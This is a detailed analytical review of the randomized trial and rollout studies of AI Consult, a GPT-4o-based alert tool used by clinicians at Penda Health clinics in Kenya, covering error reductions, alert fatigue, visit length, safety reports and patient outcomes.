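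### Coaching, repairs or practice

Physicians who rated the visit records also found a larger benefit after March 1. The table gives the relative reduction in errors, with 95% confidence intervals, among clinicians with AI Consult compared with the control group in the same period.

| Type of error | Induction period | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
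| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The interval for treatment errors in the induction period includes zero, so AI Consult may have made no difference to them that month. Korom and colleagues take the larger reductions in the main period as evidence that active deployment is valuable.

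AI Consult probably became more useful after February, especially given the fall in the left-in-red rate, but the error ratings alone don't prove it. In a rough test based on the published intervals, if the tool's true effect had been the same in both periods, a difference between them at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 7% of the time for treatment, 18% for diagnosis and 4% for history. For investigations, the reduction was slightly smaller in the main period.

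The comparison also can't show why AI Consult became more useful. By March, clinicians had faster software, alerts that appeared reliably, better prompts, coaching and a month's experience with the tool. The control group had none of these, so it can't be used to separate their effects. That would require a group of clinicians with the repaired software but no coaching, and Penda gave both to everyone with AI Consult.

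Korom and colleagues place the final repairs in the induction period and describe the two groups' left-in-red rates as diverging over the next seven weeks. Making an alert visible should change behaviour within days, so a gradual change suggests coaching or practice more than visibility. But clinicians who had learned in February that the answers came too late might have needed weeks to start paying attention again.

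Penda could have separated the effect of the coaching from that of the software repairs by finishing the repairs first and then starting the coaching in different clinics in different weeks. This matters to other clinic networks that want to copy the tool, because they can repair software once but have to pay for coaching every week.

### Fewer visits started red

Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits that started red, meaning the model's first response in any category was red, fell from 45% to 35% over the study. In the control group it stayed between 45% and 50%. A change in the patients or the prompts' wording should have affected both groups, so the share probably fell because the clinicians who saw the alerts changed how they worked.

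Fewer initial red alerts explain a good part of the drop in the share of visits left in red. In the control group, roughly 85% as many visits ended in red as started in red, since some problems disappear when a clinician finishes the record. In the group that saw the alerts, 35% of visits started in red, so the same ratio would have left about 30% in red, but the actual figure was 20%. About half of the 20-point gap between the groups therefore came from fewer visits triggering a red alert, and the other half from clinicians responding to the alerts they saw.

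Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned from the alerts and began to avoid common mistakes on their own. One clinician wrote in the survey that AI Consult "sharpens my skills", and eight of the people Obong'o and colleagues interviewed about version 1 had found it useful for learning. In Park (2025), *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, a report for TIME, Karan Singhal of OpenAI calls the effect "a bit of a surprise" because the team hadn't set out to study it. The study therefore wasn't designed to distinguish learning from other explanations.

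One of these is that alerts early in a visit improve what the clinician does later in the same visit. The medications check comes last, so a clinician who has corrected the diagnosis after a red alert will often have chosen a better drug by then. The first response on treatment may then be green even if the clinician has learned nothing lasting. This would have happened more often in March, when clinicians were paying more attention to the alerts.

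Korom and colleagues anticipated this objection and looked separately at the checks on vital signs and clinical notes, which come first. They report the same decline there, which is better evidence of learning. But the caption of the chart they cite describes final responses rather than first ones, and a second chart, which is supposed to cover treatment, has the same caption. These are probably labeling errors. Even if the first chart does show first responses, a red alert about vital signs could improve the notes that follow, so the cleanest test would use the vital signs check alone.

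### Better care or better notes

Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that satisfy the model, without treating their patients any differently.

Notes got longer in both groups. At the start, the median note was about 500 characters for clinicians with AI Consult and 400 for the control group. In the week of March 10, soon after the coaching began, the figures were 600 and 450. By the end, they were 600 and 490. The control group's increase fits one clinician's comment that better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool.

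Longer notes can still mean better care. A clinician who records a child's breathing rate has usually counted the breaths, and the next clinician can use the number. But a clinician can also write "no danger signs" without checking for them.

The two OpenAI models that also rated the visits both found about 46% fewer history errors, compared with the physicians' 32%. For treatment errors, the models found reductions of 19% and 22%, compared with 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the models' larger reductions may be explained by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. If clinicians had learned to write what one OpenAI model rates highly, related models would probably rate their visits too favorably. The physicians' inconsistent ratings could also have made the benefit look smaller than it was. For diagnosis errors, the models found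 reductions of 19% and 16%, close to the physicians' 16%, so any overrating was limited to some kinds of error.

The evidence that clinicians really learned is strongest for treatment, where the share of visits that started red fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. The medications field contains the prescription, so removing an unnecessary drug changes what the patient receives. Physicians who didn't know about the tool also found fewer inappropriate medications in the group that had it. Clinicians could avoid some treatment alerts by writing better notes, such as describing the symptoms that justify an antibiotic, but this seems unlikely to explain all of the change.

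Korom and colleagues probably overstate the benefit. They say that clinicians avoided one important treatment error for every seven to ten patients, which assumes that every red alert marks an important error. But the physicians also found treatment errors in many visits that ended yellow or green. Going by the error rates for each colour, moving a visit out of red would lower the chance of an error by only 14 to 34 percentage points, so the fall in red alerts would correspond to one fewer error in every 20 to 70 patients. This is only a rough estimate because it applies error rates for final colours to first ones.

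*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Nigeria that depended less on the notes. Health workers at two outpatient clinics drafted a care plan for each patient, which they could then revise after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics assessed the assisted and unassisted plans without knowing which was which. Because they were in the clinic, they didn't have to rely only on what the health worker had typed. The researchers also used laboratory tests.

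If clinicians learned lasting skills from the alerts, they should also keep them after the alerts stop. The randomized trial made it possible to check this, because its control group probably included many clinicians who had just lost the tool. Penda could run the model on their notes and compare them with the notes of colleagues who had never had the automatic version. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on automated reasoning for a long time may instead lose skills, and the rollout was too short to rule that out.

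### Responses in the randomized trial

The trial added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use AI Consult, but they still had some encouragement. Penda already ran regular audits, peer review and performance feedback, and many of the clinicians had probably been coached during the rollout a few weeks earlier.

The trial's panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered nearly all of them sound advice. For each alert, the panel judged how far the clinician had followed it and whether the clinician's decision was clinically justified. Only one way of combining the counts in the paper's flow diagram matches the published totals.

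| Clinician's response | Alerts | Panel judged it justified | Panel judged it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 (19.5%) | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 (57.3%) | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 232 (23.2%) | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) | 716 (71.6%) |

Clinicians did at least part of what the alert advised in more than three quarters of cases, but the panel disagreed with most of their decisions. In about two thirds of the decisions the panel called unjustified, the clinician had followed only part of the advice. Less than a third were outright refusals.

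A red alert often contains several recommendations. In the metronidazole case, a clinician who stopped the drug but didn't record teaching the mother the warning signs might count as having partly followed the alert. Whether an omission matters depends on which recommendation was left out, but in the table, a missing line of advice counts the same as a missing referral. The panel's verdict on 85% of the partial responses suggests it thought clinicians often left out something important.

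The panel may also have judged the clinicians too harshly. It accepted only 18 of the 232 refusals, but it relied on the records, and clinicians don't have to enter a reason when they reject an alert. Some may have had good reasons they didn't record, such as that the patient couldn't afford the test or had already tried the recommended drug.

These figures can't show how much difference the rollout's coaching made, because the trial's 23.2% is the share of alerts that clinicians didn't follow, whereas the rollout's 20% is the share of all visits that ended red. A clinician can partly follow an alert and still leave the visit in red. Calculating the left-in-red rate for the trial would allow a fairer comparison, though differences between the two periods would remain. Agweyu and colleagues say that uneven use of the tool may have weakened its effect on patients, which is plausible if clinicians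 fully followed only one alert in five.

### The risk of ranking clinicians by their alerts

A clinician can lower their left-in-red rate by giving better care, but also by adding a sentence to the notes to clear the alert, or by replacing a suitable treatment with one that doesn't trigger a red alert. A clinician who rejects a bad alert for a good reason gets a worse rate unless the alert then clears.

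In the safety study of version 1, Agweyu and colleagues describe a clinician who overrode a potentially unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. Another clinician followed harmful advice and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. If these had been red alerts in version 2, the metric could have lowered the first clinician's ranking and raised the second's.

Inappropriate red alerts seem to be uncommon. In the rollout, the typical clinician with AI Consult saw about 35 study patients a week, and by the end about 12 of those visits would start with a red alert. If 4% of red alerts are inappropriate, as the trial's panel found, the clinician would get an inappropriate one roughly every two weeks. Rejecting no red alerts for a week is therefore compatible with good judgment, but rejecting none for several months might mean that the clinician accepts whatever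 the model recommends.

Ranking also puts pressure on clinicians. With 57 of them, about six are always in the bottom tenth, even if all respond well. The clinician who complained about the injections wrote that "the AI rates me red", which sounds more like a personal grade than a warning about a patient. Someone who reads the colours that way has a reason to get rid of a red alert even when the treatment is right.

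There is little sign that this did much damage during the rollout. Korom and colleagues describe coaching and recognition but no financial penalties, and the physicians' ratings improved in the same weeks as the left-in-red rate. The pressure could grow if Penda makes more use of the data. Sarah Kiptinness, its head of medical services, told Park that Penda wants to give clinicians more individual feedback, such as telling someone who does well in obstetrics which parts of pediatrics to work on. That could be very useful for training if the model's alerts in each area are reliable enough.

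Penda could reduce the risk by letting clinicians mark an alert as wrong and give a short reason, then having a physician review a sample of those decisions. Alerts that the physician agreed were wrong would not count toward the clinician's rate. The physician should also review some visits that went from red to green, since the clinician may have changed only the notes or given up a good treatment. Peer champions could present the best refusals at training sessions, alongside cases where a colleague followed the alert.

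## Alert frequency, time costs and signs of fatigue

By April 2025 clinicians were ending far fewer visits with a red alert still showing, but they had used the automatic version for only 11 weeks, with active coaching for the last seven. They could still have tired of the alerts later. The clearest sign of fatigue would be clinicians responding to fewer well-founded alerts as they see more alerts overall. Frequent interruptions, longer visits and complaints are weaker signs because each can have another cause.

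### How often the tool interrupted a visit

In the group of clinicians who could see the model's responses, Korom and colleagues count 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, or about 7.5 per visit. The tool has only five checks, so on average at least two or three responses per visit came from checks that ran again after the clinician went back to a field. Some visits had more than 12 responses.

Most of these responses were probably green or yellow, which don't interrupt anyone. Korom and colleagues don't break the total down by colour or report the number of pop-ups per visit. The closest figure is the share of visits that started red, which fell from 45% to 35% during the study. If each of those visits had exactly one red alert, about one response in 20 was red. The real share is probably higher, because a visit can have red alerts in several categories, and a field that is green at first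 can turn red after an edit.

Red alerts may therefore have been a small share of responses even though they were common among visits. Penda wanted pop-ups only for material risks, but at the start nearly half of all visits triggered one. This could be because the threshold was too low or because care often fell short, and there is some evidence for both. The physician raters found treatment errors in about half of visits, so a tool that flagged every error would have to interrupt at least that many visits. But Penda's criteria also allow red alerts for gaps in the notes and for problems that can wait a few days, such as iron deficiency anemia.

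The number of alerts each clinician saw was more manageable than these percentages suggest. The typical clinician with AI Consult had 395 visits in the study. If 40% of them started red, that would have been about 160 visits, or 14 a week. Including patients who didn't consent to the use of their records brings this to about 18 a week, or three or four per working day. Reading 18 alerts as long as the one about metronidazole would take less than five minutes a week. Clinicians probably had time to read their red alerts, at least outside the busiest hours, so if they stopped, it was more likely because too many weren't worth reading.

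### Longer visits in the rollout

Visits took longer with AI Consult. The median attending time in the clinic's records was 16.4 minutes for clinicians who had the tool and 13.0 minutes for the control group.

Over Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add up to about 23,000 hours, or the work of 11 full-time clinicians. This estimate is rough because 3.4 minutes is a difference in medians, not means. Even so, the model's fee of four cents per patient is probably a small part of the tool's cost, since 3.4 minutes of a clinician's time costs more than that at any wage above about 70 US cents an hour.

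Longer notes explain only some of the extra time. By the end of the rollout, the median note was 110 characters longer in the group with AI Consult, and typing that much takes about 45 seconds at 30 words a minute. Reading one long red alert takes about another 15 seconds. That leaves more than two minutes for questions the clinician would otherwise have skipped, a second look at the patient, changes to the plan, or waiting for the software. Apart from the waiting, this is work that Penda wanted clinicians to do, but not all of them welcomed it. One wrote in the survey that the tool "takes much time because it requires adequate documentation".

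Korom and colleagues argue that clinicians spent the extra time responding to the tool's feedback. They sorted visits by the number of times the software called the model. Visits with few calls took about the same time in both groups, but the gap widened as the number of calls rose. Treatment errors, as rated by GPT-4.1, increased with the number of calls more slowly in the group with AI Consult.

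This is plausible, but the comparison is flawed because responding to an alert itself produces another call. In the control group, a visit with ten calls probably involved a complicated patient whose record kept changing. In the AI Consult group, it might have been an ordinary patient whose clinician corrected several entries after alerts. Matching visits by number of calls therefore compares complicated control patients with simpler AI Consult patients, which could make the clinicians with AI Consult look more accurate than they were. The paper's comparison of visits of the same length, which showed fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, has the same problem.

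The overall difference of 3.4 minutes doesn't have this flaw, since Penda assigned the tool at random. But each group had only about 50 clinicians, so chance differences in how fast they work could explain part of the gap. The AI Consult group also had more of its visits at clinics along the Thika Road (43%, versus 34% in the control group), where the usual pace may differ. Korom and colleagues don't report how long the same clinicians' visits took before the rollout, which would have shown how much of the gap already existed.

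### Why the trial found almost no extra time

In the randomized trial, Agweyu and colleagues found a median consultation time of 11 minutes both with and without the tool. The middle half of consultations lasted 8 to 17 minutes with AI Consult and 7 to 17 minutes without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was zero to one extra minute, well below the 3.4 extra minutes in the rollout.

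The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Their statistical test also treats every consultation as independent, but consultations by the same clinician tend to resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Of the 826 patients who answered questions about their visit, 95% called its length "just right", with similar answers in both groups, which is consistent with a small difference in visit length.

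The two studies may have measured time differently. Neither paper's main text defines when timing began and ended. The control groups' times differed by two minutes, although both groups worked without alerts, in nearly the same clinics, only weeks apart. If the rollout's attending time included time patients spent at the laboratory, for example, any extra tests that AI Consult prompted would have increased it.

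Penda's coaching probably widened the gap in visit length in the rollout by moving note-writing into the visit. If a clinician used to spend three minutes on notes after the patient left, writing them during the visit would make the recorded visit three minutes longer without adding to the clinician's total work. The control group had no such coaching, so some of the 3.4 minutes may be work that clinicians moved rather than added.

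Clinicians who lost the tool after the rollout may have kept the habit of writing fuller notes during visits, which would have narrowed the difference between the two groups in the trial. Those who still had the tool were more practised with it than in February 2025, and the software was faster. They also fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed, which takes less time than following all of them.

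The two studies also included different patients. The trial left out people who needed emergency stabilization, and its main analysis excluded visits in which more than one clinical officer saw the patient. The rollout study kept those visits if all the clinicians were in the same group. Visits with several clinicians are often long and complicated, and the rollout's time gap was largest in visits with many calls to the model. Excluding visits with several clinicians would therefore shrink both the time gap and the average visit length.

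The coaching and the clinicians' earlier experience seem the most important of these explanations. A different definition of time could easily make visits look shorter in both groups, but it is less likely to remove the gap between them. If coaching and experience are the main reasons, the tool adds little time when clinicians use it as they please. A clinic that pushes its staff to act on the alerts should plan for longer visits, though perhaps not the full 3.4 minutes longer.

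### What clinicians thought of the alerts

Of the 57 clinicians who had AI Consult, 36 answered the survey at the end of the rollout. All 36 said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. The tool's net promoter score was 78. This score is the percentage of respondents who rate their willingness to recommend the tool at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it from 0 to 6, so at least 78% gave a 9 or 10. Of the respondents, 42% were very satisfied with their own experience of it and 58% were somewhat satisfied.

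These answers suggest that exasperation wasn't widespread. But the survey didn't ask about the number of alerts or whether clinicians still read them, so anyone who was tired of them had to say so in the comments. More than a third of the clinicians with AI Consult didn't reply, and those who were tired of the tool may have been less likely to do so. The survey was anonymous, which should have encouraged honest answers, but the respondents' employer had spent the previous weeks promoting the tool and ranking them on their use of it.

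Korom and colleagues list alert fatigue among clinicians' complaints, without saying how many people mentioned it. One respondent considered AI Consult a good tool but suggested "reducing prompts". Another complained that "it keeps on changing the approach of management". The software doesn't send the model's earlier responses back to it, so a clinician can follow one recommendation and then receive a different one. This may be more discouraging than an ordinary false alarm, because the clinician has already followed the earlier advice.

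The complaints about red alerts for injections and single urgent doses are also worrying. These treatments are common in urgent care, so the same false alarms could recur often. A clinician who has learned to close every alert about an injection may also close one about a dangerous injection.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also 94.5% positive, but clinicians rated only 12.5% of responses. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, an earlier version of the paper by Obong'o and colleagues, reports that clinicians rated version 1 guidance in 31% of cases and that 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

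The share of responses that clinicians rated fell from 31% to 12.5%, but this does not show a loss of interest. Version 2 returned about 7.5 responses per visit, so clinicians still gave nearly one rating per visit. The rise in negative ratings from 0.5% to 5.5% is more telling, and makes sense for a tool that gives unrequested advice. The overall figure may also hide a worse result for red alerts, because clinicians can easily give a thumbs-up to green messages that approve of their work.

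In NPR's July 2026 story, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri said she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time. She said the other half are less helpful but seldom wrong, and she still likes having them. Njeri is only one user, and she was talking about the tool's advice in general, not just the red alerts. Her description fits the trial, in which the expert panel rated 92% of red alerts safe and appropriate. Correct advice can still be nothing new to an experienced clinician. This matters little when the advice is behind a yellow bell, but if half of the pop-ups were like this, clinicians would have a reason to start skipping them.

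### Whether responses declined as alerts accumulated

As a group, clinicians responded to a growing share of red alerts over the rollout. In the first weeks, the number of AI Consult visits that ended red was about 80% to 90% of the number that started red. By the end, it was 57%. This ratio is only a rough guide, because a visit can end red without having started red. Still, it fell a lot, and fatigue should have raised it.

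The comparison by number of calls also shows no sign that clinicians began closing alerts unread after the first few in a difficult visit. If they had, the difference in treatment errors between the groups should have been smaller in visits with many calls, but it was larger. This is weak evidence because of the differences between the patients.

Neither result rules out fatigue. The improvement came while Penda was repairing the software and coaching clinicians every week, and either could have masked growing fatigue. An average can also mask fatigue in individual clinicians. The late setback among the clinicians who left the most visits in red is the closest thing to a sign of fatigue in either study, though they may never have liked the tool.

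Neither study reports whether individual clinicians responded less as they saw more alerts. The trial gives one set of figures for all 1,000 reviewed alerts, without separating April from July, and its main text doesn't give the number of alerts per visit. The question of fatigue is therefore still open by the test that Ray and colleagues recommend.

Penda's logs should contain most of the data needed to check for alert fatigue. An analyst could put each clinician's red alerts in order and check whether the clinician corrected the flagged problems less often as the alerts accumulated. Acknowledgment times would also help, if the software recorded them. A clinician who used to take 15 seconds to close a pop-up and now takes one second has probably stopped reading them.

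The analyst would also have to allow for learning, which can look like fatigue. Suppose a clinician gets 30 well-founded red alerts in the first month. Twenty are about simple omissions, such as a missing breathing rate, and the clinician fixes 18 of them. Ten are about harder judgments, and the clinician acts on five. The response rate is 77% (23 of 30). Two months later, the clinician has learned to avoid half of the simple omissions, so there are only ten simple alerts, and the clinician fixes nine. There are still ten hard alerts, and the clinician again acts on five. The overall rate has dropped to 70% (14 of 20), although the rate for each kind of alert is unchanged. To distinguish learning from fatigue, physicians who didn't know the dates would need to sort a sample of early and late alerts by type and by whether they were well-founded.

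Comparing experienced and new users in the trial could also help detect fatigue. About half of the trial's 52 clinicians with AI Consult had probably already seen 11 weeks of alerts, and the rest were new to the automatic version. The experienced group had also received the coaching, which should have made them more responsive. If they still acted on fewer well-founded alerts than the newcomers, that would be strong evidence of fatigue. If they acted on more, the coaching might be the reason.

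Within 12 months of the trial's publication, Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes, alerts and colours for the 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed in depth. Outside researchers could use them to count the red alerts per visit. But the sample averages only about 19 visits for each of the 103 clinicians, too few to follow one clinician's responses over time. That would require the complete logs, which Penda holds.

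## Urgent cases the alerts caught, missed or failed to deliver

Clinicians may tolerate many unneeded alerts if the tool sometimes catches a patient in real danger. Such patients are rare in primary care, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

### A yellow alert for a fast heart rate

Michigan Public reports that Vyonne Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. AI Consult showed a yellow alert advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Through her stethoscope she heard a whoosh, which can be a sign of a heart defect. Njeri says the boy would have just gone home without the alert. A specialist confirmed the defect and started him on medication, and he may need surgery.

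Clinicians can ignore yellow alerts. In the story, the yellow box pops up by itself, but if Penda still used the bell that Korom and colleagues describe, catching the urgent case depended on Njeri opening an optional message about a baby who seemed to have a cold.

Yellow was still a defensible choice. Fever and crying both speed up an infant's heart, so most feverish babies with a fast pulse have nothing wrong with their hearts, and a pop-up for each would produce many false alarms. But this boy had a serious condition, so clinicians can't assume a yellow alert is safe to skip.

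GPT-4o responded to a heart rate that somebody had measured and typed in, and didn't detect the heart defect itself. Njeri found the murmur by examining the child. The visit was a few months before the story appeared in July 2026, so it wasn't part of either study. Nobody has reported how many similar alerts were false alarms, or how many heart defects the tool missed.

### Twelve safety reports from the rollout

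Patient safety reports provide a small but more systematic set of cases from the rollout. Any Penda employee has been able to file one since 2020, and many come from the customer service team after a patient has been harmed or nearly harmed. The reports can include harm that nobody could have avoided, such as a reaction to a drug the patient had never taken before.

Staff filed 12 reports during the rollout study. Penda's team reviewed each one and checked what the model had returned during the visit.

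| What happened to the warning | Control group | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| The model raised an alert, but shadow mode hid it | 3 | 0 |
| The model raised an alert, but the clinician didn't see it or didn't follow it | 0 | 3 |
| The model didn't suggest a safer course | 0 | 3 |
| The record lacked key details, or the patient left early | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk for the patient. In six of the 12 cases, they thought the alerts might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them.

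The table can't show how often AI Consult catches dangerous mistakes. If a clinician saw a red alert and corrected a dangerous prescription, the patient probably came to no harm and nobody filed a report, so the reports from clinicians with the tool leave out its successes. The control group's reports don't have this problem, but there were only five.

The higher number of reports in the group with AI Consult is also weak evidence that the tool had an effect. That group had slightly more visits, and it would get seven or more of the 12 reports about 44% of the time even if the tool had no effect on reports.

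### An infant's death and alerts that may not have appeared

One of the seven reports from clinicians with AI Consult concerned an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation and later died. The model had returned several red alerts, which recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen.

Korom and colleagues don't know whether the clinician saw the alerts. The visit took place early in the induction period, before Penda had fixed the unreliable red alerts or begun tracking acknowledgments. The model had assigned the right colour and given relevant advice, but the rest of the software may not have delivered it.

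Alerts that work only some of the time can create a new risk, because a clinician who expects a pop-up for every critical problem may take the lack of one as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong. The clinician could detect the failure from the missing green checkmark, but only by remembering to look for it.

The record software could also have detected this danger without a language model, by comparing the recorded low oxygen reading with a fixed limit and showing a warning immediately. Penda had built similar rules in 2019 and 2020. A fixed rule for a few extreme readings would have given the clinician a second warning that didn't depend on GPT-4o or the internet connection to it.

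Korom and colleagues explain the other two unheeded warnings in less detail. They say the guidance in these three cases came in red or yellow alerts, so at least some of it may have been in yellow alerts, which appeared as a bell icon that clinicians could choose to open. They also say clinicians ignored critical alerts in some cases, but they don't identify which ones.

### A death in the control group

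The second patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The model returned several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the control group and couldn't see them.

Two other control reports also involved hidden red alerts. In one, the clinician had not followed up signs of anemia, and in the other, the clinician had written an unsafe prescription for a newborn.

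Penda could have shown everyone the alerts for a short list of emergencies, such as chest pain with a fast heart rate. Such visits are rare, so this would have done little to weaken the comparison between the groups. Penda couldn't have had someone review every hidden alert as it came in, because about 40% of control visits, or roughly 7,600, ended in red. The study didn't take a warning away from the control clinicians, who had never had the automatic version of AI Consult.

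### Judging whether the deaths were preventable

Korom and colleagues report that both deaths "were judged to be potentially preventable with correct AI Consult use". "Correct use" fits neither case well, because the clinician in the control group had no access to the tool and the infant's clinician may never have received the alerts.

It is also a judgment made in hindsight. The reviewers knew that the patient had died, so they knew which warning to look for in the record. The clinician had to decide which warnings mattered before knowing the outcomes, while seeing a queue of patients, most of whom would recover.

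A red alert in the record of a patient who died isn't strong evidence on its own, since nearly half of the control group's visits started red. The content of the alerts is better evidence, because in both cases they identified the part of the body that seemed to be affected and recommended a sensible next step.

Following that advice might not have saved either patient. The infant might have been too ill for oxygen to be enough. Penda's clinics don't seem to have electrocardiograms or cardiac enzyme tests, so the young adult would probably have needed a transfer to a hospital for a proper heart examination. The outcome would then have depended on the cause of the chest pain, how quickly the patient got there and what treatment the hospital could give.

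Penda could test its reviewers' judgment by mixing the records of harmed patients with those of similar patients who recovered, and hiding the outcomes. If reviewers still judged the same alerts urgent, the claim that heeding them could have prevented harm would be more convincing.

### Problems the model missed

In three visits where clinicians had AI Consult, its feedback didn't include a safer course. In one, the clinician misdiagnosed a child in a case involving a peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. In another, the clinician prescribed a drug that should not be used in the first three months of pregnancy. In the third, the clinician overlooked a positive test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers and that antibiotics can usually clear.

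The pregnancy case is the most surprising, because ordinary software handles this kind of problem well. A drug database can warn clinicians whenever they prescribe a medicine that should be avoided in pregnancy to a patient recorded as pregnant. GPT-4o may flag one such prescription and miss another. Penda could run a short list of fixed drug rules alongside the model without adding many alerts.

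The *H. pylori* result may have arrived after the clinician finished the record, and nothing triggers another check after that point. Korom and colleagues don't say whether this happened. If the result was already in the record, the model missed it.

Version 1 made a potentially more dangerous omission in a case that Agweyu and colleagues mention in their safety study. It didn't suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, although an ectopic pregnancy can cause such pain. The physicians counted this as a major gap in reasoning.

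Korom and colleagues are right that the tool didn't actively cause harm in the three rollout cases, but the safety study defines harm more broadly, and the child's ulcer case might have counted against the tool under that definition. Korom and colleagues don't report the alert colours for these visits, so it isn't clear whether any clinicians got a falsely reassuring green checkmark.

### Details that never reached the record

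In the remaining three reports, AI Consult could not have changed the outcome, because either the clinician never entered the necessary details or the patient left before the clinician could complete their care.

The model can flag a missing detail if the rest of the record points to it, but it has no basis for flagging a symptom that the patient never mentioned and nothing else in the notes suggests.

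The alerts for both infants depended on someone taking a measurement. At the Penda clinic whose pulse oximeter had gone missing during the pandemic, the model would have had no low oxygen reading to flag. It could at best have prompted staff to take one, and they would first have had to find an oximeter.

The model may also get the poorest notes for the visits where it is most needed. In the safety study, physicians found safety concerns in 39 of the 62 initial records they rated totally inadequate (63%), compared with 36 of the 250 they rated high quality (14%). Part of this gap may come from the method, because a physician who reads a bare note can't tell whether the clinician took precautions without recording them. But the model can't tell from such a note either.

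A language model can also add reassuring findings that the clinician never recorded. In one version 1 response, GPT-4o wrote that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinician's note didn't mention hydration. In version 2, an assumption like this could produce a green checkmark when the clinician should have got a reminder to examine the patient.

### Hospitalizations and deaths in the randomized trial

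The trial used follow-up calls to find serious harm, which was more reliable than waiting for staff to report it. A study physician reviewed each suspected event from the calls, and the panel of family physicians then decided whether AI Consult was responsible. An independent safety board reviewed interim data, including after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend stopping the trial.

Agweyu and colleagues report 33 serious adverse events: 27 hospitalizations and six deaths. The reviewers concluded that clinicians had managed all these patients appropriately and that AI Consult had caused none of the events. Fourteen patients (0.3%) in the group with the tool and 17 (0.4%) in the control group died or were hospitalized. That is 31 patients for 33 events, so two may have had two events each, such as a hospitalization followed by death.

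After adjustment, the odds of death or hospitalization were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% lower to 94% higher. The tool could have prevented almost three of these events per 1,000 patients or added slightly more than three. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

The finding that the tool caused no serious events is reassuring, but a trial of this size can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose the tool's advice seriously harmed a fraction *p* of patients. The chance of finding no such case among the 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group would be

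(1 − *p*)⁴⁶⁹³

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.064%, or one patient in 1,560. At Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 250 seriously harmed patients. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers would recognize every harm and that the trial's patients were typical. The trial left out people who needed emergency care when they arrived, and a mistake is most likely to be fatal in such patients.

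*From model failure to system harm* (2026) uses the Penda studies to argue that monitoring should separate what the model recommends, whether clinicians adopt or correct it, and what happens to patients. The trial's finding on serious events covers only what happened to patients. Physicians found some unsafe advice in both versions of the tool, and clinicians may have prevented harm by rejecting it. Even if AI Consult didn't cause a death, it may have missed a chance to prevent one. In the main text, Agweyu and colleagues don't say how many of the 14 patients had triggered a red alert or how their clinicians had responded.

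Public statements about the trial are sometimes more confident than this evidence allows. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion section warns that the trial was too small to detect rare severe events and that similar results in the two groups aren't evidence of equal safety.

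PATH considered expanding the trial to find out whether the tool reduced serious events. After the safety board's first meeting, PATH hired two outside academics to work out how many patients this would take. Their simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times the number enrolled, and PATH and its partners decided not to extend the trial.

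Penda sees that many patients in about three months, so it could look for rare harms through routine monitoring. For every death or emergency hospitalization, it could record whether the model raised an alert, whether the alert appeared on the screen, and what the clinician did next. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who wasn't involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active".

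## Effects on clinical errors and patient outcomes

In the rollout study, physicians found fewer errors in the records of clinicians who had AI Consult, but neither study showed that those clinicians' patients had better outcomes.

### Errors in the rollout's records

Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate 5,666 visits from the whole rollout. The main result uses only visits from March 1 onward, after Penda had repaired the software and started coaching clinicians. The table shows how often a physician found a clinically meaningful error. The two error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions and numbers needed to treat.

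| Type of error | Control group | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 13.9 |

The relative reduction is the difference between the two groups as a share of the control group's rate. For treatment errors, the difference is about 7.2 percentage points, which is 12.7% of the control group's 57%. The number needed to treat is 100 divided by the same difference, or 13.9, so clinicians would have to use AI Consult in about 14 visits to avoid one visit with a treatment error. The published confidence interval gives a range of about 10 to 26 visits.

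The number needed to treat here is based on records in which a physician would otherwise have found an error, whereas most medical research bases it on patients who avoid something like a heart attack. Some of the errors are as mild as prescribing an unnecessarily broad antibiotic.

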